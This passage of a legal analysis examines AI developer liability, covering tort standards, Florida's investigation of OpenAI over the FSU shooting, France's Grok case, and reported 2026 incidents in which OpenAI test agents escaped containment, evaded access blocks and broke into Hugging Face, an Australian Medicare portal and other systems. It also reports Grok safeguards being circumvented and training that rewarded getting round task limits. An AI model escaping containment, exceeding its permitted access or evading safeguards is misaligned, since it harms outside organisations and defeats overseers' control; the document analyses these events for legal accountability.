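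Members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 about whether to revive it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a law that also covers testing and development, and compared AI to an exploding phone charger. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, is already a complete set of rules. The AI Act lets regulators fine a developer, but the fine does not go to the people the developer harmed.

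### Three standards of civil liability

Negligence, product defect and strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would each suit different AI accidents.

| Rule | What the claimant must prove, besides harm and causation | Where it fits AI best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed a duty and failed to take reasonable care | Ignored warnings, careless testing | No settled standard of care |
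| Product defect | The AI system was a product with an unsafe design or poor warnings | Consumer chatbots | Disputes over product status and alternative designs |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity stays highly dangerous even with reasonable care, and is uncommon | Experiments that could injure outsiders | Courts apply it to very few activities |

Negligence covers products, services and experiments, but the claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty. In a suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A design-defect claim is closer to negligence than the term "strict liability" suggests, since both usually depend on whether a safer option's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. However, a claimant alleging a design defect does not have to prove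 what the developer's staff knew.

Under the third rule, which is much stricter, a company that uses explosives to clear rock pays for the damage even if it took every sensible precaution. The economic argument for this rule is that under a negligence rule, a careful company does not pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to consider blasting less. An AI developer under the stricter rule might run fewer risky experiments or delay a release.

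Offering a chatbot would probably not count as an abnormally dangerous activity, because more than a billion people use AI. Training or testing an agent that can break into computers is a better candidate, since few companies do it and nobody can yet guarantee that the agent will stay contained. Developers would cite a 1990 decision, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid*, in which Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability to a chemical spill from a railway car because ordinary care could have prevented it. American courts have also generally refused to apply it to gun makers, since the danger comes from how other people use the guns. That reasoning would protect a developer if a criminal misused its model, but not if the developer's own agent caused the harm. California has relied on public nuisance, another old claim, in its suit over agents that broke into outside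 systems.

### Should the courts lead?

Ketan Ramakrishnan and two colleagues would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives, but in the Wall Street Journal in 2024, Ramakrishnan called it the best way to regulate AI. Tort law already applies without a new statute, and judges can adapt a duty of reasonable care to technology that legislators did not foresee. It also leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who know more about their models than regulators do.

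Some evidence suggests that lawsuits change developers' behaviour. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and while Garcia's case was pending, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and senators were also pressing both companies at the time, so the suits may not be the only reason for the changes.

Sceptics complain that courts act late and inconsistently, and the chatbot cases largely support them. Almost two years passed between Setzer's death and a settlement that left the main legal questions undecided. The claims against OpenAI are now before many courts, which could rule differently on the same chatbot. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that legislators should pass a law imposing a duty of care on chatbot companies.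 That would give developers a rule before another death, though judges would still have to decide what care requires.

Courts can act quickly when a claimant points to a specific danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within one business day, a judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to her lawyer, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. But she could name the man and his account, and OpenAI had already suspended it. Lawyers doubt that a lawsuit could stop an AI catastrophe in advance, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*. Before a model had hurt anyone, a claimant would have to persuade a judge that it threatened them in particular.

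## Is an AI company an accomplice when a user commits a crime with its chatbot?

Families who sue over chatbots can win money but cannot send anyone to prison. In April 2026 Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University (FSU) on 17 April 2025, in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six others. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner with murder and intend to seek the death penalty.

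### Florida's criminal investigation

On 9 April, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a general investigation of OpenAI, alleging that its activities had "facilitated the recent FSU mass shooting" (Fabbro, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He opened a criminal investigation on 21 April, after prosecutors had reviewed the conversations in which Ikner allegedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning the attack. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026).

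His theory rests on Florida's law of principals. Under it, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts is as guilty as the person who carries it out. But Florida's standard jury instructions also require that the helper consciously intended the crime to take place and said or did something meant to assist or encourage it.

The state subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting possible crimes to the police. The subpoena covered every version in force between March 2024 and April 2026. It also demanded a list of everyone working on ChatGPT and charts of OpenAI's management on three dates, including the day of the shooting. These records could show who was responsible for the safety rules and when the rules changed. The published list did not include internal messages about Ikner's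 account, which would be the most direct evidence that an employee knew what he was planning.

OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, said that ChatGPT gave "factual responses to questions with information that could be found broadly" in public sources and did not encourage illegal activity (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible*). She added that the company had volunteered information to the police and was cooperating with investigators.

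By early December 2026, Florida had not announced a charge against OpenAI or any of its employees. The investigation was still under way on 8 September, when Uthmeier said he would also seek new penalties for chatbot companies that abet crimes (Rohrer, 2026, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes in Florida*).

### The civil suits over the shooting

Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state is seeking civil penalties over claims of product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices. The state also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance.

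The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's misrepresentations and "careless introduction" of ChatGPT meant that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages". This conflates two standards. Carelessness can support a negligence claim, but it does not make anyone an accomplice to murder. The complaint also accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and alleges that he personally chose which features went into production. Evidence of that might help a prosecutor charge an individual with recklessness, but it would not show that Altman wanted anyone to be shot.

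The suit refers to two shootings whose alleged perpetrators reportedly asked ChatGPT questions beforehand. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support, according to Wise Sports Radio's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to state court, ruling that the federal court had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer protection claims (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI developing new models until it added safety measures (Kveglis, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, 2026). *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) lists the request as still under deliberation. An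 injunction would not require proof of a crime, so Florida could win one even if the criminal investigation led to no charges.

Victims have brought their own cases in federal court. The widow of a man who died in the attack has sued, as has Reese Gourley, a student whom the gunman shot. Gourley wants punitive damages as well as compensation (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). In October OpenAI asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It argued that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

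Victims who sue have an easier task than prosecutors in one respect, because they do not have to prove that anyone at the company intended to help the user commit the crime.

### What if ChatGPT were a person?

Uthmeier's comparison depends on how much Ikner revealed, because even a human who gave the same answers would not necessarily be guilty. A librarian who took her visitor for a student writing an essay would have committed no crime. If he had told her what he was planning and she kept answering, jurors might infer that she wanted him to succeed, though she could still argue that she didn't care whether he did. In an earlier motion, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what Ikner planned, Law360 reports.

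Florida cannot charge ChatGPT, however, because it is not a person. Respondeat superior would make OpenAI liable for an employee's crime, but a chatbot is not an employee, and courts have never treated software as having the intent that criminal law requires. ChatGPT answers automatically, so quite possibly nobody at OpenAI saw the conversations before the shooting. To convict the company as an accomplice, prosecutors need a person who had the required intent, or some legal substitute for such a person.

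The case that OpenAI's executives were accomplices is weak. They knew that some of their users would be criminals, as the head of any telephone company does, but that is different from wanting a particular murder to happen. The case against an employee who had read Ikner's messages and left his account open would be stronger. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the employee meant to help him, and an overworked reviewer who misjudged the danger would not have meant to.

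Combining what several employees knew would not establish a company's intention either, because the judge in the Bank of New England case did not let jurors infer intention that way. The Australian approach of looking for a company's state of mind in its routine practices might come closer, but no American court has used it to convict a company of murder.

Courts could instead treat the chatbot as if it were an employee. Just Security considers this possibility for AI agents and expects disputes over whether the agent acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. The guide also discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which an airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, but a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on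 its website. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal did not need to find that anyone or anything had intended to mislead the customer. A prosecutor who relied on the employee analogy in Florida would have to prove that ChatGPT itself intended a murder, at least partly to benefit OpenAI.

Several state legislatures have followed the Model Penal Code, under which a company is guilty of an ordinary crime such as murder only if its board or a senior manager authorised, committed or recklessly tolerated it.

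Manslaughter would be a more promising charge. In Florida it includes killing by "culpable negligence", which roughly means reckless disregard for human life. Prosecutors would accuse OpenAI itself of recklessness, as Michigan prosecutors did with the Crumbley parents, and would not have to show that anyone shared Ikner's purpose. The subpoena for dated safety policies suits this charge better than an accomplice charge, because the policies might show that managers knew a safeguard was failing and did not fix it.

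A prosecution would still be difficult. According to Just Security, a developer might face charges if it had repeated, credible warnings that people were using its model for specific, imminent and serious harm, and chose not to adopt feasible safeguards. General awareness of misuse is unlikely to be enough. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming service. Florida would also have to prove the disputed claim that ChatGPT's answers made a difference to the shooting.

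### Backpage, FedEx and Twitter

American courts and prosecutors have often had to decide when a business that serves criminals becomes their accomplice. The clearest convictions concern Backpage, a classified advertising site that the Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 prosecutors charged seven people connected with the site under the Travel Act and other laws. The Travel Act required prosecutors to prove that the defendants intended to promote or facilitate prostitution, which is close to what they must prove about an accomplice.

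According to the indictment, Backpage's staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, coached advertisers on how to get past the site's rules, and capped the number of alerts they sent to a national centre for missing and exploited children. The chief executive, Carl Ferrer, and the sales and marketing director pleaded guilty and testified against the other defendants.

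In November 2023 a jury convicted three more officers, but it found one of them, the co-founder Michael Lacey, guilty only of a money laundering offence and could not agree on most of the other charges against him. It also acquitted two managers who had supervised the moderation of ads. Even with two insiders as witnesses, the prosecutors could not persuade jurors that everyone involved had the necessary intent.

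In 2014, prosecutors charged FedEx with delivering drugs for illegal online pharmacies. They alleged that regulators and members of Congress had warned the company several times, and that it kept shipping even after pharmacy owners were arrested and convicted. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations, but FedEx went to trial. Four days in, the Justice Department dropped the case without explanation. The judge had just asked to hear from two federal drug agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for online pharmacies.

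The Supreme Court considered the same problem in a civil case, *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on New Year's Day 2017. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. The family argued that the companies knew Islamic State was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, did too little to remove it, and recommended its posts through their algorithms.

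The justices rejected the claim unanimously. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had treated Islamic State like any other user. The recommendation algorithms matched people with content without regard to what it was. (The court asked for similar proof of intent in 2025, when Mexico sued American gun makers.)

Just Security compares Backpage with FedEx and identifies three factors that prosecutors, judges and jurors consider when they try to infer a company's intent. The table also applies these factors to *Taamneh* and Florida's allegations.

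| Company | How specific was the help? | Did it mainly serve criminals? | Was the business built around them? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpage | Staff reworded individual ads | Largely | Yes, it pursued the market for prostitution ads | Guilty pleas and some convictions |
| FedEx | The same deliveries as for other customers | No | No, pharmacies were a small part of its trade | Charges dropped |
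| Twitter, Facebook and Google | The same accounts and recommendations as for other users | No | No | Claim rejected |
| OpenAI | Answers written for one user | No | No sign of it | No charge announced |

OpenAI's position looks weakest on how specific the help was. FedEx carried closed parcels and Twitter passed on posts that other people had written, whereas ChatGPT composes a new answer to each question and can adjust it as the user explains what he wants. *Taamneh* is also a weaker precedent for OpenAI than it first appears. The victim's family did not allege that the gunman had used Twitter to plan the attack, but Florida alleges that Ikner used ChatGPT to prepare his. The justices also left room for cases in which a business supplies a routine service in an unusual way, or sells goods so dangerous that supplying them to a terrorist group would amount to helping with an attack.

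But specific help matters because it is evidence of intent. A Backpage employee who changed the wording of an ad had read it and decided to help the advertiser. Nobody at OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's answers to Ikner. To use this factor against OpenAI, prosecutors would need evidence that employees had deliberately made ChatGPT more helpful to people planning violence, for instance by removing a safeguard because it was driving such users away.

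The other two factors strongly favour the developer of any general-purpose chatbot. They would not protect a company, and it would look very much like Backpage, if it took a model anyone can download, removed its safeguards, advertised it on forums for fraudsters and gave subscribers tips on wording their requests.

These three factors come from two prosecutions, one of which never reached a verdict, so they are a guide to how people reason about intent, not a legal test. They fit the Justice Department's stated policy. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse. He was talking about digital assets such as cryptocurrencies, though he described the law as "technology neutral". His remarks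 do not bind Florida's prosecutors, who apply state law.

### An offence that needs less than intent

In New York, a person can be guilty of criminal facilitation without sharing the criminal's aim. The offence consists of providing the means or opportunity for a crime while "believing it probable" that the recipient intends to commit one, and the help must actually aid the offender. Facilitating most felonies is a misdemeanour, but facilitating murder is a felony with a maximum sentence of 15 years.

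Suppose a shopkeeper hears a customer say he is going to kill his brother, and sells him a knife anyway just to make the sale. The shopkeeper is probably not an accomplice, because he doesn't want the brother dead. In New York, he could still be guilty of facilitation if the customer then used the knife.

An AI company could be prosecuted for this offence once someone there had read a user's plans, believed them, and let the chatbot keep helping. Believing that some unknown fraction of millions of users are dangerous would probably not be enough, since the offence concerns aid to a person who intends a crime. Even if an automatic filter rated a conversation as 90% likely to involve planned violence, prosecutors would still need to show that a human being saw the rating and believed it.

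Facilitation would therefore only partly fill the gap in Florida's theory. It could also discourage developers from having staff read alarming conversations, because an employee cannot believe a threat they never see. Arlen describes the same problem with monitoring, and a legislature that copied New York's offence would have to address it, perhaps by requiring human review of the most serious alerts.

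### Does free speech protect the answers?

OpenAI's description of ChatGPT's answers as factual and publicly available could also support a First Amendment defence. The First Amendment protects a great deal of speech about crime, such as a newspaper's explanation of how a burglar got into a museum or a novelist's detailed description of a murder. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state cannot punish someone for advocating lawbreaking unless the speech is directed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it.

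*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best-known limit on that protection. In 1993 James Perry murdered three people in Maryland, including a disabled eight-year-old boy. The boy's father had hired Perry so that he could inherit the money from a legal settlement. Perry owned *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers published by Paladin Press, and had followed many of its instructions. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

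A trial judge dismissed the case, treating the book as advocacy protected under *Brandenburg*. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reinstated it. It reasoned that detailed instructions given to help someone kill are part of the crime, as a lookout's warning would be, and that the First Amendment does not protect them just because they are words. Paladin settled in 1999 before trial, paid the families and stopped selling the book.

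The decision would be a strong precedent against OpenAI if Paladin had not made an unusual concession. To get an early ruling on free speech, Paladin agreed that the court should assume the company intended criminals to use the manual for murder. The judges thought a jury could have inferred that intent from the manual's content and marketing even without the concession. They also warned that the First Amendment might protect a publisher that merely knew or foresaw that someone could misuse its information.

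Free speech may therefore make little difference to a criminal charge of aiding murder. Prosecutors would have to prove that someone at OpenAI wanted to help Ikner kill. If they could, the *Paladin* reasoning would defeat a free speech defence, and if they could not, the charge would fail even without that defence. The defence matters more in the victims' suits, which rely on negligence and product defects and so need no proof of intent. The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). She could argue that she objects to how the company designed and supervised its product, as Megan Garcia did in her case against Character.AI. OpenAI can answer that any harm from the design came only through the information in the replies.

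The public availability of information does not by itself rule out accomplice liability for supplying it. A man who tells a killer where the victim lives, hoping the victim will die, is an accomplice even if the address is in the telephone book. But it is harder to infer that someone had a criminal purpose when the information they supplied is ordinary and easy to find.

### France's case over Grok

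Paris prosecutors have gone further than Florida's by naming the people and companies they want judges to charge. In January 2025 they began investigating X, Elon Musk's social network, over the alleged manipulation of its algorithm. They later added complaints about Grok, a chatbot that Musk's company xAI built and made available on X. Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and Grok had written in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection, although it later corrected the claim. Around the start of 2026, Grok also produced large numbers of sexualised images of real women and children at users' request.

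Investigators searched X's Paris offices in February and invited Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to interviews on 20 April. Neither came. On 6 May the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, gives a translation of the suspected offences. They include:

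- complicity in possessing and distributing sexual images of minors;
- distributing AI-generated sexual images of people who had not consented;
- denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok";
- running an online platform to enable illicit transactions, as part of an organised group;
- several offences involving personal data, private messages and the manipulation of a computer system.

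The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and its holding company under formal investigation. This is a preliminary charge that comes before any decision to hold a trial. If the suspects ignored a summons, the judges could issue a warrant with the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

X "categorically denies any wrongdoing" and called the allegations "baseless" and the February search "staged". Musk called the search a "political attack". In January X had announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, but later tests found that the restriction did not fully work. According to Clubic's *Un utilisateur génère des contenus illégaux avec Grok, xAI l'attaque en justice* (2026), xAI sued a user in July for allegedly getting round Grok's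 safeguards to make illegal images. In the suit, xAI presents itself as a victim of the user's wrongdoing.

The French case is easier to make than Florida's. Under French law, an accomplice is someone who knowingly helps another person prepare or commit an offence, so prosecutors do not have to prove that Musk wanted users to make illegal images. According to Quartz (2026), the allegation is that he and X knew what people were doing with Grok. Many of the images were public on X, whereas Ikner's conversations were private. Newspapers were writing about the images by 3 January, so the company can hardly claim ignorance after that date.

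Grok's output could also be illegal in itself. ChatGPT's answers to Ikner, as OpenAI describes them, were lawful information that became dangerous because of what he did next. A sexual image of a child, however, is illegal as soon as it exists, and Grok's replies appeared on X, which belonged to the same group of companies. Prosecutors can therefore argue that X distributed some of this material itself, which would make it more than an accomplice. They must still tie the offence to a person, because under French law a company is guilty only of offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. They may have named Musk and Yaccarino to meet that requirement.

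The United States has refused to help French prosecutors investigate X. *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X's alleged "complicity"* (Petrequin, 2026) describes a letter, first reported by the Wall Street Journal, in which the Justice Department accused France of trying to draw Washington into a "politically charged criminal proceeding" against an American business. Musk welcomed the refusal, posting "This needs to stop." In March, the French had written to American authorities to suggest that the uproar over Grok's images might have been staged to raise the value of X and xAI before a stock market listing.

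In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was calling, in a book due out on 2 September, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, according to *Elon Musk* (Noude, 2026). That suggests the judges had not yet granted the request her office made in May. French courts can try defendants in their absence, but without American help the judges may struggle to obtain xAI's internal records, which would be the best evidence of who knew what Grok was producing and when.

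## Is a developer guilty when its AI agents break into computers unasked?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. Prosecutors could not charge OpenAI as an accomplice, because there was no human criminal for it to help, whereas in the Florida case there is a human gunman to charge. They would have to show that OpenAI committed the crime itself, and the main American hacking law punishes only people who enter a computer intentionally.

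### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. It had reduced the safeguards it uses in public products but meant to keep the agents off the internet. They got out, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also entered the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own network.

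A prosecutor would want to know what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the Axios report give this sequence:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to the message board but decided that the test did not need to stop.
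- On 4 July, the agents caused an outage. Security staff investigated and closed the weaknesses they found, and the tests resumed within days.
- From 10 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem after the outage, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The company also says that the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board, although some of their colleagues did.

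Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July. OpenAI writes that its monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July and that it then notified Hugging Face. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. The order of events could matter because the agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network on 19 July. If Hugging Face warned OpenAI before then, OpenAI left the tests running after it knew.

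Other cases took longer to become public. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It also wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach about three months later. He said "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI agents may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki to exchange messages, which OpenAI confirmed only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, *OpenAI's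 AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own test records and find that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. A misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models they had no access. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that Meta gave a similar explanation for a model that hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure.

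These differences affect how strong a criminal case would be. If Anthropic's staff thought their test was offline, they could not have intended it to reach anyone outside. OpenAI's staff had seen agents on the internet more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, element by element

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to punish hackers. Its main provisions distinguish how someone got into a computer from what harm they did there.

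| Provision of section 1030 | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional | None required |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing | Intent to defraud |
| Sending damaging code, (a)(5)(A) | No access required, but the sender must act knowingly | Intentional damage |
| Recklessly causing damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional | Reckless |
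| Causing damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional | None required |

The provision on reckless damage looks the most promising for a prosecutor, and several of its elements would be easy to prove against OpenAI. A "protected computer" includes almost any machine connected to the internet, so Hugging Face's servers qualify. The access was plainly unauthorised. "Damage" means impairing data, a program or a system, or making it unavailable. Copying files might not count as damage, but taking control of a server probably does.

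A prosecutor could also argue recklessness. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert for the law firm Ballard Spahr, that a company could be reckless if it gave a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, disabled its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside. The warnings in May and June would support that argument.

OpenAI could argue that recklessness requires a gross departure from accepted standards, and that its rivals contained their tests no better. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor test models, or on written instructions to restrain them. A common practice can still be reckless, but jurors may hesitate to convict one company for it.

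The provision applies to a person who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. Cohen and colleagues make a plausible case that OpenAI was reckless. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the company meant to enter Hugging Face's computers, which would be harder. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion.

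Victims can also sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000. Investigating an intrusion on this scale would easily cost more than that. Plaintiffs face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors, but they must prove the same violation, including the required state of mind.

### Who accessed the computer?

A court would have to decide who accessed the computer before it could ask whether the access was intentional. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, considered this question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for a customer, using the customer's account. Amazon objected, and in March a trial judge ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant out of password-protected accounts.

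The appeal judges lifted the order. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that they read "access" as entering a computer system and "whoever" as a person, not a software tool. The assistant sent pictures of the customer's screen to Perplexity and received instructions back, but only the customer's computer communicated with Amazon. The judges therefore thought the customer had accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help.

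This reasoning protects developers whose agents do what a customer asks. It would help OpenAI much less in the Hugging Face case, because there was no customer and OpenAI chose the task and ran the agents itself. If software cannot access a computer in the legal sense, either OpenAI accessed Hugging Face or nobody did. The judges said the result might be different for an agent that had more autonomy or communicated more directly with a website's servers. Their ruling was also preliminary, about whether Amazon was likely to win.

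The ruling could mean that no one is guilty when an agent breaks into a computer while working for a customer. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find a cheap flight, and it breaks into the airline's booking system to get one. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, the traveller may be the person who accessed the airline's computers, but the traveller did not intend a break-in. If the developer did not intend one either, neither has committed the crime.

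### A program that spread too far

The nearest precedent is the case of Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University who in November 1988 released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He wanted to expose poor security on the early internet, and he tried to make the program hard to notice. But he misjudged how fast it would multiply, and it crashed machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. He and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping it, but too late to do much good. A jury convicted Morris under the Act, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

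In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a federal appeals court in New York upheld Morris's conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, rejecting his argument that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The court held that "intentionally", in the version of the Act then in force, applied to the access and not to the harm.

The decision would help prosecutors against an AI developer. A developer could not escape liability by showing that its agents did more harm than it expected, or by arguing that a human must direct each step, since Morris's program spread without further orders. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the case supports liability whether people blame the AI or the humans who ran the test.

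That conclusion is too strong for OpenAI's case. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and was wrong only about how quickly it would copy itself. OpenAI says it never wanted its agents to enter any outside computer. The judges in Morris's case also noted that Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986, so that the law would apply to people who clearly meant to enter someone else's files. An AI developer would be in Morris's position if it told an agent to get into as many companies' networks as it could, just to see how far it would go, and the agent then crashed a hospital's computers.

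The Ballard Spahr alert also cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a federal judge in Georgia let a car owner sue over a remote software update that had unintended effects. Again, the access was deliberate, since Porsche meant to send the update to its customers' cars.

### Does weak containment show intent?

California's lawyers call the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous but tested them in a "flawed and exploitable" environment with too little supervision. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, made the same point to the Associated Press with a tiger. An owner who leaves the cage unlocked does not intend the tiger to hurt anyone, but knows that it could. (Courts have often held owners of wild animals strictly liable, as they do people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities.)

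OpenAI could reply that it tried to contain the agents, which it would not have done if it had wanted them to break into Hugging Face. It cut them off from the internet, and after the outage it removed the access they had gained, then restarted the tests.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different states of mind. A test environment with restricted internet access is good evidence that OpenAI did not want its agents to get out, and also that it knew what they might do if they escaped. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk. The precautions are mainly evidence for OpenAI under the present Act, but they would help prosecutors prove that awareness under a law against recklessly releasing a dangerous agent. Good precautions would still be a defence under such a law.

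Prosecutors might argue in response that OpenAI was deliberately ignorant. American courts generally require that the defendant believed a fact was probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Staff who investigated an alert and closed the weaknesses they found were not avoiding the truth, even if they stopped looking too soon. Deliberate ignorance is also a way of proving knowledge, which is not enough because the Act requires intention.

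They could also combine what the May team, the on-call staff and the security leaders each knew. OpenAI's explanation that its leaders did not know all the facts resembles the Bank of New England's failed defense. But combining what different people knew would not prove intent.

METR found records in which some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical". If an employee had written that while breaking into Hugging Face for the company's benefit, respondeat superior could have made OpenAI guilty. But no court has yet attributed a computer program's reasoning to its owner in this way.

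OpenAI also discovered that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round the limits of their tasks. Bant's theory is that a company reveals its state of mind in the systems it runs. A judge who followed it might treat training that rewards break-ins as a sign of what the company wanted. But OpenAI says it found the pattern only when it reviewed the training after the attack. If a developer found such a pattern and continued the training, its claim that it never wanted break-ins would be much less convincing.

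Later incidents will be harder to excuse, because a developer that runs the same kind of test after dozens of escapes may know that another is practically certain. That would count as knowledge under the Model Penal Code, but a judge would still have to decide whether knowledge is enough under a law that uses the word "intentionally".

### Washington's position

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, several weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization". An executive order can make prosecutors spend more time on AI cases, but it cannot change what they have to prove. The words "utilizes" and "employing AI agents" are also a better fit for a hacker who controls an agent than for a company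 that loses control of one.

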